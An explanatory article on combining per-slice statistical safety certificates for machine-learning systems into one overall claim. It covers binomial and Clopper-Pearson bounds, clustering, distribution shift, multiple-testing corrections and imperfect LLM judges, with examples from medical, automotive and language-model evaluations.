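# Combining safety guarantees for separate slices into one overall claim

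## What a guarantee for one slice says

Statistical certification means testing a system on a random sample of inputs and using the results to calculate an upper bound on how often the system fails. Drug regulators and reliability engineers rely on the method, and researchers now apply it to machine-learning systems such as chatbots, medical classifiers and driver-assistance software. These systems tend to do well on some kinds of input and badly on others, so testers often divide the inputs into slices and bound the failure rate in each. The developer then has ten or fifty bounds but wants one claim about the whole system. There are several methods for combining the bounds, and they produce claims with different meanings, but every method starts from the bound for a single slice.

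### Slices and averages

A *slice* is a defined part of the input space, such as a topic, a software tool that an assistant can call, a patient group, or a driving scenario. Slices form a *partition* if they do not overlap and together cover every input. The *traffic share* of slice j, w_j, is the fraction of inputs that fall in it. Its *risk*, R_j, is the true failure rate there, which is the rate that unlimited testing would give. (Where failures come in degrees, R_j is the true average of a bounded loss, and the counting formulas below need replacing.) Since testers cannot observe R_j directly, they compute bounds or thresholds from a *calibration set*, which is labelled data held out from training.

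For a partition, the overall failure rate is the weighted average w_1R_1 + w_2R_2 + … + w_JR_J, which can be low even when one slice has a high failure rate. For example, if a system fails on 30% of inputs in a slice with 5% of the traffic, and on 1% of all other inputs, its overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 2.45%, well below a limit of 5%.

Medical systems provide many real examples. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that the overall scores concealed. The alarm filter in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) met its overall limit of 5% but went wrong in 16 of 213 cases (7.5%) where the patient's monitor had no usable pulse signal, compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) where all the signals were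 present. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a method designed to include the right answer 90% of the time did so for about 99% of people aged 18 to 39 but only 82% of those over 60, who face the highest cardiovascular risk.

Cars show the same pattern, which can also repeat within a slice. According to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, automatic braking for pedestrians cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. *AAA*, in AASHTO Journal, summarises tests in which impact avoidance at night rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. With high-visibility clothing, though, the night results ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss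 of detection. A good overall figure for night would therefore still hide the failure to detect some people in high-visibility clothing, such as road workers in reflective jackets.

### The two numbers in a certificate

A *certificate* for a slice is a statement, based on test data, that R_j is at most α, the *risk limit*. The *error budget*, δ, is the allowed probability, over the random draw of the test data, that the certificate is wrong. For example, "at most 5%, with 95% confidence" means α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. The two are easy to confuse here because they happen to be equal.

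Choosing α is a value judgment about how much failure is tolerable. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that a public authority should fix it openly, before any testing, because engineering alone cannot supply it. (They write δ for the acceptable failure rate and use α for the statistical error, the reverse of the convention here.)

The error budget, δ, covers the possibility that a slice's true risk exceeds the certified limit but the tester happened to draw an unusually easy sample from it. It does not describe the chance of failure on the next input. If a slice has a true risk of 4%, the system will fail on one input in 25 on average, and a certificate of "at most 5%" is still true. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, explain that 95% confidence means that if testers repeatedly drew fresh data, 95% of the intervals they computed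 would contain the true value. People often read it as a 95% probability that this particular interval contains the true value, which is a different statement and needs further assumptions.

A guarantee that leaves out δ can fail often. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares rules for setting a model's decision threshold from calibration data. The plain rule, which takes the observed error rate at face value, failed to meet its guarantee in 147 of 190 evaluations, on average in 29% to 48% of calibration draws. A rule that adds a margin for chance reduced that share of draws to between 1.5% and 2.7%, but made 51 to 165 fewer decisions per 1,000.

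### When every test passes

Suppose a tester draws n inputs from a slice by *independent sampling*: each comes from the same distribution, and no draw affects another. If the slice's risk is R, the system passes all n tests with probability (1 − R)^n. If R is above α, that probability is below (1 − α)^n. So a tester who certifies only after n clean tests, with n large enough that

(1 − α)^n ≤ δ,

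will issue a false certificate with probability below δ. Solving for n gives n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α). For α = δ = 0.05 this is 58.4, so 59 clean tests suffice. As a check, 0.95^59 is 0.0485 and 0.95^58 is 0.0510, just too large.

| Risk limit α | δ = 10% | δ = 5% | δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Extra confidence is cheap and a lower risk limit is expensive. Cutting δ from 10% to 1% doubles the number of tests, while cutting α from 10% to 1% multiplies it by about ten. (The cheapness of δ matters later, since a claim about many slices at once requires a smaller δ for each.)

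In medicine, the δ = 5% column is called the "rule of three". Because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, zero events in n patients put the risk below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the seminal warning that zero observed events do not mean zero risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety staff also apply the rule to slices, such as age and sex subgroups.

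For language models, Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean run on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, bounds the harm rate at 0.57%, about one in 174. That bound is useful for common harms but far too weak for rare catastrophic ones. Verifying the one-in-a-billion limit that Levy and Perl borrow from aviation would take about 4.6 billion clean tests at 99% confidence. Their own method needs fewer tests because it fits a normal curve to the model's confidence scores, so the certificate depends on that curve as well as on the tests.

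The rule also sets a minimum slice size. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026) states that, for α = δ = 0.1, a group with fewer than 22 answered cases in the validation data cannot be certified, whatever the model.

### When some tests fail

Requiring zero failures often rejects good systems. A system with a true risk of 1%, one fifth of a 5% limit, passes 59 tests in a row only 55% of the time. So testers need a bound that allows for some failures.

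Let K be the number of failures in n independent tests. If the risk is p, the probability of k or fewer failures is the binomial sum

P(K ≤ k; p) = Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i), for i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) counts the ways to choose i tests out of n. The sum falls steadily as p rises. The *Clopper-Pearson upper bound* is the value of p at which it has fallen to exactly δ. Any higher risk would make a result this good rarer than δ. With k = 0 the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n), which is the zero-failure rule again, and if every test fails the bound is 1.

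With δ = 0.05, a tester who sees 2 failures in 100 tests has an observed failure rate of 2% but an upper bound of 6.16% on the true rate. The tester therefore cannot certify that the true rate is at most 5%.

The tester can reach the same decision without computing the bound. They assume the risk is exactly α, compute the probability of k or fewer failures, called the *binomial p-value*, and certify if it is at most δ. In the example, the probabilities of zero, one and two failures are 0.0059, 0.0312 and 0.0812, which add up to 0.118. This is above 0.05, so the tester again does not certify. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Available Guardrails* that the two approaches always agree, because the binomial sum falls as p rises and so reaches δ at or before α exactly when its value at α is at most δ. The p-value is more useful when there are many slices, because most methods for combining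 them take p-values as input.

For α = δ = 0.05, the tester can allow one failure in 93 tests, two in 124 or three in 153. Good systems are more likely to pass the longer plans. A system with a true risk of 1% passes the 153-test plan 93% of the time. As the true risk approaches the limit, a system needs more tests to have a good chance of passing. Priye and colleagues calculate that a system with a 5% error rate needs 179 tests for an 80% chance of a certificate at a limit of 10%. A system may therefore miss a certificate only because it had too few tests.

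The familiar "plus or minus two standard errors" interval is no substitute for Clopper-Pearson. It comes from the central limit theorem, which describes averages of large samples, and Bowyer and colleagues point out that it shrinks to zero width when a system passes everything. In their simulations, 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. They prefer the Wilson interval, an approximate formula, or a Bayesian interval, because they consider Clopper-Pearson wider than necessary. That seems right for error bars on a chart, but a certificate has to keep its probability of error below δ in every case, which Clopper-Pearson does by construction. In simulations reported in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026), Clopper-Pearson's coverage never fell below the nominal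 95%.

All of this assumes that the tester settled the plan in advance. Priye and colleagues require the tester to fix the model's reliability score, the division into groups, the order in which to try thresholds and the distribution of inputs before drawing the certification sample. The tester also needs to fix the number of tests. If a system's risk is just over 5%, a tester who discards any batch of 59 tests that contains a failure and tries again with a new batch, up to three batches in total, will certify the system about 14% of the time.

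δ also does not limit the share of issued certificates that are false. If a developer submits only systems with a risk of 6%, each has a 2.6% chance of passing all 59 tests, which is below δ, yet every certificate issued is false.

### Tests that depend on one another

The binomial formula multiplies probabilities across tests, which is valid only if the tests are independent. Ten readings from one patient, or ten turns of one conversation, are not independent, because whatever makes the system fail on one probably affects the rest.

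Suppose a tester runs 60 tests, ten on each of six patients, in a slice whose true risk is 5%, and all of them pass. If the tests are independent, the probability of this result is 4.6%, which is within the nominal error budget of 5%. If each patient's ten tests always pass or fail together, there are effectively only six tests, and the probability is 0.95^6, or 74%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between tests on the same patient raises the probability to about 12% under the beta-binomial, a standard model of such clustering.

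The *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the observed failure rate, where m is the number of tests per cluster and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. Dividing the total number of tests, n, by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), language models answered 120 prompts 20 times each, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 responses were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was three times what it would be if clustering were ignored, so the test was equivalent to roughly a thousand independent questions.

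The effective sample size is useful for flagging dependence between tests, but it is a poor input to an exact bound. Kaur advises against putting it into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which assumes a whole number of independent trials, and recommends modelling the dependence directly. Drawing one test at random per patient or conversation avoids the problem altogether but discards data.

A guarantee also depends on whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, which reported harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to harmful output. But users receive individual responses, and nobody can calculate the share of responses that were harmful from the published figures.

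*Exchangeability* is a weaker condition than independence. Data are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are one patient's ten readings in shuffled order, even though those readings are dependent. The binomial bound requires independence, but exchangeability is enough for some of the methods for combining slices.

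### Three kinds of shift

A certificate applies to the distribution that supplied the tests, and deployment can depart from it in three ways.

*Mix shift* is a change in the traffic shares while each slice stays the same inside. In winter, for example, people drive more in the dark, but the night roads are the same. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this "sub-population shift" and writes it as a change of weights, from Σ w_j p_j(x, y) to Σ v_j p_j(x, y), where p_j describes inputs x and outcomes y within slice j. Each slice's certificate remains valid, but the pooled risk can change a lot. The image detector in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) had one threshold for a pooled limit of 20%. Fakes made up 0–2% of the images it accepted for some image generators and 23–30% for others, so a rise in the popularity of the harder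 generators would be enough to break the limit.

*Covariate shift* is a change in how often different inputs occur while the chance of failure on each input stays the same. For example, if a car often misses pedestrians in reflective jackets and more pedestrians start to wear them, the car will fail more often, even though its chance of missing a pedestrian dressed a given way is unchanged. When the input determines the slice, mix shift is a special case of this. Covariate shift can also happen within a slice, and then the slice's own certificate may fail. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the test and deployment distributions, a test with no failures puts no limit on the deployment risk, because the failures may all lie among inputs that are very rare in testing and very common in deployment.

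*Outcome shift*, which the literature usually calls concept shift, is a change in the chance of failure on the same input. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of soft drinks, whose names vary across the United States, so a translation that is right in one region can be wrong in another. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness similarly change over time. The inputs may look the same as they did during testing. Priye and colleagues observe that, in that case, comparing old inputs with new ones does not show how to correct the certificate.

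## What the overall claim can mean

A developer with certificates for many slices can make at least four different claims about the whole system. Any of them might appear in a summary as "risk at most 5%", but they permit very different failures.

| Claim | What must hold | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled guarantee | The average risk over all inputs, under stated traffic, is at most α | The system fails most of the time in a small slice |
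| Simultaneous guarantee | Every slice has a risk of at most α | With probability up to δ, one or more slices are above α |
| False discovery rate control | On average, at most a chosen fraction of the certified slices are above α | Those slices have a very high risk, or most of the traffic |
| Calibration-average guarantee | Each slice's risk, averaged over possible calibration sets, is at most α | The developer's actual calibration set leads to a risk well above α |

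The calibration-average guarantee is for developers who use the calibration set to adjust the system, for instance to choose the confidence score below which a chatbot declines to answer. A different calibration set would have produced a different threshold and so a different risk. If the system is already fixed, R_j is a single number, so there is nothing to average.

### Which claims imply which

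The simultaneous guarantee is the strongest of the four. If the slices form a partition, the overall risk is Σ w_j R_j. When every R_j is at most α, this sum is at most α too, because the traffic shares add up to 1. The developer does not even need to know the shares. (If slices overlap, the sum is no longer the overall risk and the argument fails.)

A simultaneous guarantee also controls the false discovery rate. With probability at least 1 − δ no certificate is wrong, and in the remaining cases all of them could be, so the expected fraction of wrong certificates is at most δ. A simultaneous guarantee also nearly implies the calibration-average guarantee. A slice's risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ and at most 1 otherwise, so its average risk is at most (1 − δ)α + δ, or 9.75% when α = δ = 5%.

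None of the other claims implies the simultaneous guarantee, and false discovery rate control does not even imply the pooled one. Suppose a developer certifies 20 slices at 5% and only one certificate is wrong. That slice has 62% of the traffic and a risk of 20%, while the other 19 have 2% of the traffic each and a risk of 1%. The overall risk is then 12.8%.

A guarantee that risk averages at most 5% over possible calibration sets can hold even if the risk is 10% for half of those sets and zero for the other half. The developer has only one calibration set and cannot tell which half it belongs to.

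### From a pooled bound to a single slice

A pooled guarantee does limit the risk in each slice, but often only weakly. No term in Σ w_j R_j is negative, so no single term can exceed the total, R. Hence w_j R_j ≤ R, and

R_j ≤ R / w_j.

With R = 1%, a slice with 2% of the traffic can have a risk of 50% if all the failures fall in that slice. For a slice with 1% of the traffic or less, the inequality gives no information.

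A tester who uses a pooled bound to hold a 2% slice to a 5% failure limit needs that bound to be 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. Establishing it at 95% confidence takes 2,995 tests without a failure, compared with 59 if the tests are drawn from the slice itself. The 2,995 tests would cover every slice of at least that size at once, but they are hard to pass. A system that fails 1% of the time everywhere is well within the 5% limit, yet it has practically no chance of passing 2,995 tests in a row.

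To bound the average risk, the developer can also use a different limit for each slice. If U_j is the upper bound on risk for slice j and w_j is that slice's share of traffic, the overall risk is at most Σ w_j U_j. Levy and Perl use this idea to build a "risk budget", in which the regulator sets an overall limit and divides it among operating conditions, weighting each by how often it occurs. With an overall limit of 1%, for example, a car maker might be allowed 4% at night (10% of driving), 1.5% at dusk (20%) and 0.4% by day (70%), which adds up to 0.98%. Unlike a single limit for every slice, such a budget depends on accurate traffic shares.

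### Inputs that belong to no slice

A list of slices rarely covers everything, since users raise topics that nobody listed and drivers meet conditions that nobody tested. Let w_0 be the share of such inputs. Without tests, their risk could be 100%, so the overall bound becomes

Σ w_j U_j + w_0.

If the listed slices cover 97% of the traffic and each has a bound of 2%, they contribute 1.94%. The remaining 3% of the traffic contributes 3%, more than all the listed slices together, and the total is 4.94%. (The sum is valid only when all the bounds in it hold at once, so the error budget has to cover them jointly.)

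One remedy is to test the remainder as its own slice. If 59 inputs drawn at random from it all pass, its bound falls from 100% to 5% and the total falls to 2.09%. The tester has to draw these inputs from real traffic, keeping only those that fit no listed slice, because invented examples would not be a random sample.

The other remedy is for the system to refuse such inputs. If refusals do not count as failures, the total falls to 1.94%. But the system has to recognise the inputs first, and Levy and Perl leave that to a separate detector that runs during operation. If the detector misses one outside input in ten, the missed inputs make up 0.3% of the traffic and raise the total to 2.24%. The developer should also publish the refusal rate, since a system can meet any limit by refusing enough inputs.

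A slice that the tester examined but could not certify enters the sum at the upper bound on its failure rate and is not part of the remainder. With 2 failures in 100 tests, for example, that bound is 6.16%.

### Slices that are sampled rather than listed

Sometimes the natural slice is a single prompt. A language model's output is usually partly random, so each prompt has its own failure rate over the possible responses. Testers can't list every prompt, but they can draw m prompts at random, try to certify each one, and count the number certified, s.

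Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, combine the two levels as follows. Suppose that a certified prompt has a failure rate of at most φ, and that a share p of all prompts would receive a certificate. The system succeeds at least 1 − φ of the time on those prompts, and the tester assumes that it always fails on the rest. The overall success rate is therefore at least (1 − φ)p. The tester does not know p, but Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average strays from the true average, supplies a lower bound. With probability at least 1 − ψ,

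overall success rate ≥ (1 − φ) × max{0, s/m − √(ln(2/ψ) / 2m)}.

The study concerned harmless changes to prompts, such as typos and different formatting. A certificate meant that the model would answer correctly on at least 90% of the altered versions of an example, so φ was 0.1. The researchers reserved 30 examples per task for the overall bound. With ψ = 0.05 and m = 30, the sampling margin is 25 percentage points, so even a model that earned all 30 certificates would have a guaranteed success rate of only 68%. (Clopper-Pearson would raise this to 81%.)

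For Qwen-3-8B with formatting changes, the less conservative version of the method certified 9.4% of examples on average and gave an average overall guarantee of 2.0%. Correcting a systematic shift that the changes caused in the model's outputs raised these figures to 55.7% and 37.9%. Accuracy on altered versions of certified examples was close to 100%, so the guarantees were very conservative.

If the certificates for single prompts come from sampling, some will be wrong. When each prompt with a failure rate above φ has at most a δ_1 chance of being certified, up to a share δ_1 of all prompts may be falsely certified, so the tester has to subtract δ_1 from the certified share.

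*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this subtraction by calculating guaranteed bounds for each prompt. The program reads the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. A fixed checker accepts or rejects each finished response. The probability of an acceptable response is at least the total probability of the responses accepted so far, and at most 1 minus the total for those rejected. In a toy example, eight runs of the model narrow the range to 0.58–0.91.

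BEAVER classifies a prompt as safe if the lower bound is at least 0.9, as risky if the upper bound is below 0.9, and as open otherwise, so the toy prompt is open. For each task, the researchers drew 300 prompts at random from a collection that pairs benchmark requests with adversarial instructions. They calculated a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of risky prompts. On a code-writing task, Llama-3.3-70B had 155 risky prompts, 25 safe and 120 open, and the 95% interval for the risky share was 45.9% to 57.4%.

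Only the lower end of this interval is a claim about the model, namely that at least 45.9% of the prompts in the collection are risky. The upper end limits the share that BEAVER classifies as risky, and any of the open prompts may be risky too. The published certificates can therefore show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe.

For a safety claim, a tester would count the safe verdicts instead. On a toxicity task, Qwen3-4B received safe verdicts on 142 of 300 prompts. With φ = 0.1 and ψ = 0.05, the two-level formula then guarantees that at least 35.5% of responses are acceptable. Averaging the prompts' lower bounds gives a much higher figure. The average was 68.4%, and subtracting the same sampling margin of 7.8 points leaves 60.6%. Counting verdicts discards information, since a prompt with a lower bound of 0.89 adds nothing to the count.

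### What the error budget leaves out

BEAVER's bounds are exact only relative to the checker. For toxicity, the checker was another machine-learning model, whose mistakes carry over into every verdict.

The error budget covers only bad luck in sampling, not mistakes in how the tester draws or grades the tests, and such mistakes tend to affect all slices at once. If the tester samples 50 slices separately, bad luck is unlikely to invalidate most of the certificates together, but one flawed grader can invalidate all 50. A flawed *sampling frame*, the source from which the tester draws inputs, can do the same. For example, if a company takes its test conversations only from its own staff, its medical, legal and coding slices all lack conversations with ordinary users.

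Suppose a system has a true risk of 8% in every slice, but the grader misses half of the failures, so the risk appears to be 4%. A tester who requires 59 clean tests for a limit of 5% will certify a given slice 9% of the time, which exceeds a δ of 5%. Collecting more data makes a false certificate more likely, and with 10,000 tests per slice and the usual allowance for failures, the tester will certify almost every time.

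Testers often use language models as judges because human grading is slow and expensive. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge from the same model family as the system under test may share its blind spots and so inflate its score. Stronger judges reduce bias but don't remove it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), changing the order of the answers flipped 32% of verdicts from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and between 12% and 15% from the stronger MiniMax models. Majority votes among copies of one judge helped less than expected because the copies tended to make the same mistakes.

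### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A tester can measure a judge's errors on human-labelled examples and allow for them. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. If a system's true risk is exactly α, the judge flags a share

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)α

of its outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the same kind of correction with a judge that has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 10%. That judge would flag 13% of outputs from a system with a true risk of 5%, but only 40% from a system with a true risk of 50%. Uncorrected scores therefore make good systems look worse and bad systems look better.

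Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a certification test. People label a small set of outputs, and the judge labels both this set and a much larger one. The tester estimates TPR and FPR from the small set, calculates α′, and subtracts a margin for sampling error in both sets. For δ = 5% the margin is

1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/n_J + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/n_1 + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/n_0],

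where n_J is the size of the large set, and n_1 and n_0 are the numbers of failures and acceptable outputs in the small one. The tester certifies the system if the judge flags a smaller share of the large set than α′ minus the margin.

A judge can easily be too weak to certify a system. Suppose the judge has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 10%, the risk limit is 5%, and there are 10,000 judged outputs and 100 human labels, five of which are failures. The corrected limit is 13% and the margin is 5.1 points, so the system can be certified only if the judge flags less than 7.9% of outputs. But the judge would flag about 10% even if the system never failed. Human labels alone would do better, since 59 labels with no failures are enough for a certificate.

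Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge helps, given large samples. Under this condition, if a system has a true risk of 3% and the limit is 5%, a judge that catches 90% of failures must wrongly flag fewer than about 1.7% of acceptable outputs. Otherwise the tester is more likely to certify the system using the human labels alone.

The researchers tested the method on two toxicity-classification datasets and on SafeRLHF, a dataset for testing whether generated answers are safe. The method kept the rate of false certificates at about the intended 5%. With good judges, it certified acceptable systems considerably more often than human labels alone. *Prediction-powered inference*, which uses the human labels to correct the judge's average without modelling TPR and FPR, usually did even better. No method matched a hypothetical tester who knew the judge's error rates exactly.

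The 5% is approximate because the proof relies on normal curves and includes an error term that shrinks only as the samples grow. In one false certification the researchers describe, the true risk was 41% and the limit was 30%. The small set had 25 examples, and the 17 acceptable outputs among them gave an estimated FPR of 53%. That estimate must have been too high, since the judge flagged only 45% of the large set, which also included failures. The inflated estimate raised the corrected limit to 67%, so the system passed.

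The method also uses one TPR and one FPR for all outputs, and Feng and colleagues leave separate estimates for different types of response to future work. This is a serious gap for slice-by-slice certification. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures in English but 50% in another language, with an FPR of 2% in both. If three quarters of the failures are in English, the pooled TPR is 80%, and the corrected limit on the share of flagged outputs is 9.8% for α = 10%. In the other language, a system with a true risk of 15% would have only 9.2% of its outputs flagged, so with enough tests it would be certified as "at most 10%". Such differences are plausible, because *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reports that judges are sensitive to language and to the wording of their instructions.

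The tester can fix this by estimating the judge's error rates separately in each slice, but that may take enough human labels to make the judge unnecessary. To find 20 failures in a slice with a risk of 5%, people have to label about 400 outputs. Those labels alone would put the slice's risk below about 7%, which is enough for a 10% certificate. Another option, which needs fewer labels, is to establish a minimum TPR, t, that holds in every slice. The judge then flags at least a share t × R_j of the outputs in slice j, so R_j is at most the flagged share divided by t. If the judge catches at least half of the failures in every slice, the tester can bound each slice's risk by doubling the upper bound on its flagged share.

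### What a regulator would be told

In Levy and Perl's proposal, the same authority sets the risk limit and the range of inputs that the certificate must cover. The developer reports an upper bound on the failure rate, the sampling procedure, and any input regions it could not certify. The system passes if the bound is within the limit. Other bodies can repeat the tests and may refute the certificate, which is harder with the process documents that developers file now.

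An overall claim can go beyond what the tests measured. In the example of a camera system for automatic braking, the limit is one failure per billion hours of operation, but the procedure measures the chance that glare, lens scratches or sensor noise will change the classification of a single image. At 30 images a second, the system processes 108,000 images an hour. If one misread image counts as a failure, a rate of one in a billion per image is roughly one in 10,000 per hour. The procedure also starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out pedestrians whom the network misses in clear conditions.

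The required sample size is a further obstacle. Levy and Perl fit a normal curve, which reduces the number of tests needed around each image, but they then average across images with Hoeffding's inequality. With that inequality, a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10^18 images. They present the case as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate.

A regulator would also need to know how the developer divided the risk budget. Levy and Perl expect scratched lenses to be uncommon but to cause failures often. If 1% of driving happens with a scratched lens, the failure rate in that condition can be up to 100 times the overall limit while the total stays within budget. A regulator who sees only the total has a pooled guarantee, which gives little assurance about the risk to pedestrians when a car's lens is scratched.

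## Making every slice guarantee hold at once

If a developer certifies many slices separately, each with an error budget of 5%, the chance that at least one certificate is false can be far above 5%. Suppose there are 50 slices, each with a true risk just above the limit and a nearly 5% chance of passing its test anyway. The developer should expect two or three false certificates, and the probability of at least one is about 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. Statisticians call the probability that at least one of a group of statements is wrong the *family-wise error rate*. A simultaneous guarantee has to keep it at or below δ.

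### The union bound

Let A_j be the event that the certificate for slice j is false. The *union bound* is the inequality

P(at least one A_j occurs) ≤ P(A_1) + P(A_2) + … + P(A_J).

To prove it, let N be the number of false certificates. Since N is never negative, the probability that N is at least 1 cannot exceed the expected value of N. That expected value is the sum of the probabilities P(A_j), whether or not the events are independent.

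*Bonferroni's rule* applies this bound by giving each of the J slices an error budget of δ/J, so that the budgets add up to δ. If every test has to pass, the number of tests needed in each slice becomes n ≥ ln(δ/J) / ln(1 − α). For α = δ = 5%:

| Slices | Error budget per slice | Clean tests per slice | Clean tests in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 | 59 |
| 5 | 1% | 90 | 450 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 135 | 6,750 |
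| 500 | 0.01% | 180 | 90,000 |

The amount of testing needed per slice only triples as the number of slices grows from 1 to 500. Most of the increase in total testing comes from having to test every slice.

How much Bonferroni's rule wastes depends on how the certificates are related. It wastes very little if the slices do not overlap and the tester samples each one independently. With 50 slices, the exact budget for each would then be 1 − 0.95^(1/50), or 0.1025% instead of 0.1%, and each slice would still need 135 clean tests.

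The rule is stricter than necessary when certificates tend to be wrong together, which can happen when they rely on the same test data. If 50 certificates were always right or wrong together, the family-wise error rate would be 0.1%, although the developer was willing to accept 5%. But a tester who doesn't know how the certificates are related can't safely use larger budgets, because the family-wise error rate equals the sum of the certificates' error probabilities if no two can be wrong at the same time.

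### Unequal budgets and Holm's method

The budgets only have to add up to δ, so they need not be equal. Suppose a developer has 200 tests in slice A and 65 in slice B, with α = δ = 5%. An equal split gives each slice a budget of 2.5%. Slice B then cannot pass, because its p-value is 3.6% even with no failures. Slice A can pass with up to three failures.

If the developer gives 1% to slice A and 4% to slice B, B passes with no failures. A can still pass with three failures, since the p-value for three failures in 200 tests is 0.9%. A's limit stays the same because the budget it gave up was too small to allow a fourth failure.

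The developer has to fix the budgets before seeing the certification results. If the developer waits and then gives the whole 5% to whichever of the 50 slices did best, the chance of a false certificate returns to 92%.

*Holm's method* lets the thresholds depend on the results. The tester sorts the slices by p-value, smallest first. The smallest p-value must be at most δ/J, the second at most δ/(J − 1), the third at most δ/(J − 2), and so on. The tester certifies slices in this order and stops at the first one whose p-value exceeds its threshold.

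In the proof, a slice is unsafe if its risk exceeds α, and only unsafe slices can receive false certificates. Suppose there are J_0 unsafe slices, and consider the first one that the tester certifies. Any slices certified earlier are safe, so there are at most J − J_0 of them. At least J_0 slices therefore remain at that step, including this one, so its threshold is at most δ/J_0. A false certificate thus requires at least one of the J_0 unsafe slices to have a p-value of at most δ/J_0. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most J_0 × δ/J_0 = δ. Like Bonferroni's rule, Holm's method works under any form of dependence.

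For example, suppose that 30 of 50 slices have 140 clean tests each and the other 20 have 120. Their p-values are 0.08% and 0.21%, respectively. Only the first 30 meet Bonferroni's threshold of 0.1%. Holm's method raises the threshold to 5%/20, or 0.25%, once those 30 have passed, so the other 20 pass too. If every slice had 120 clean tests, none would pass under Holm's method, because its first threshold is the same as Bonferroni's.

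Holm's method certifies at least as many slices as Bonferroni's rule with equal budgets, so it is the better choice for pass-or-fail decisions at a fixed limit. Bonferroni's rule is still useful when the developer wants an upper bound for each slice, for instance to average the bounds, weighted by traffic share.

### Adding risks instead of error budgets

Engineers also use the union bound to add up risks. If a system works in several steps and a run fails when any step fails, the risk of the run is at most the sum of the steps' risks. Bonferroni's rule instead adds up the chances that the certificates are wrong. Both calculations may be necessary. If ten steps each have a certificate of "at most 1%" with an error budget of 0.5%, the whole run has a certificate of "at most 10%" with an error budget of 5%.

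*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) applies both calculations to a system that detects network attacks. A language model first classifies a piece of network traffic, for example as a denial-of-service attack, and then identifies the attack's variant. At each step the model gives a set of possible labels, and the step fails if the set omits the correct label. Li calibrated each step to fail at most 5% of the time on average, so the union bound limits the failure rate of the whole run to 10%.

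Li then audited the calibrated systems on labelled traffic, using 3,500 test cases from one dataset and 1,376 from another. There were 12 combinations of model and dataset. Averaged over them, the results were:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Observed rate of runs in which any step failed | 7.3% |
| Upper bound from auditing "any step failed" directly | 8.6% |
| Sum of the two steps' intended limits | 10.0% |
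| Sum of the two steps' audited upper bounds | 10.6% |

Each combination had five random divisions into calibration and test data. Li used Bonferroni's rule, allowing each division a 1% chance of error so that all five direct bounds would hold together with 95% confidence. The direct audit gave a lower figure than the 10.0% limit and a stronger guarantee, since the 10.0% limit holds only on average over possible calibration sets.

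This depended on having enough data. In an earlier audit with 397 and 109 test cases, the direct bound averaged 12.4%. Even with the larger audit, the bound was below 10% for only 7 of the 12 combinations.

One advantage of a direct audit over adding up the steps' bounds is that it counts a run once even if both steps fail. The exact risk for two steps is p_1 + p_2 − q, where p_1 and p_2 are the steps' risks and q is the probability that both fail. If each step fails 5% of the time, the run fails 10% of the time if the failures never coincide, 9.75% if they are independent and 5% if they always coincide.

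In one of Li's datasets, the correlation between the steps' failures averaged 0.58, and all six models had direct bounds below 10%. In the other, the average correlation was close to zero, and only one model had a direct bound below 10%. The correlation seems to come from inputs that are hard at both steps, because it was about as strong when different models performed the two steps.

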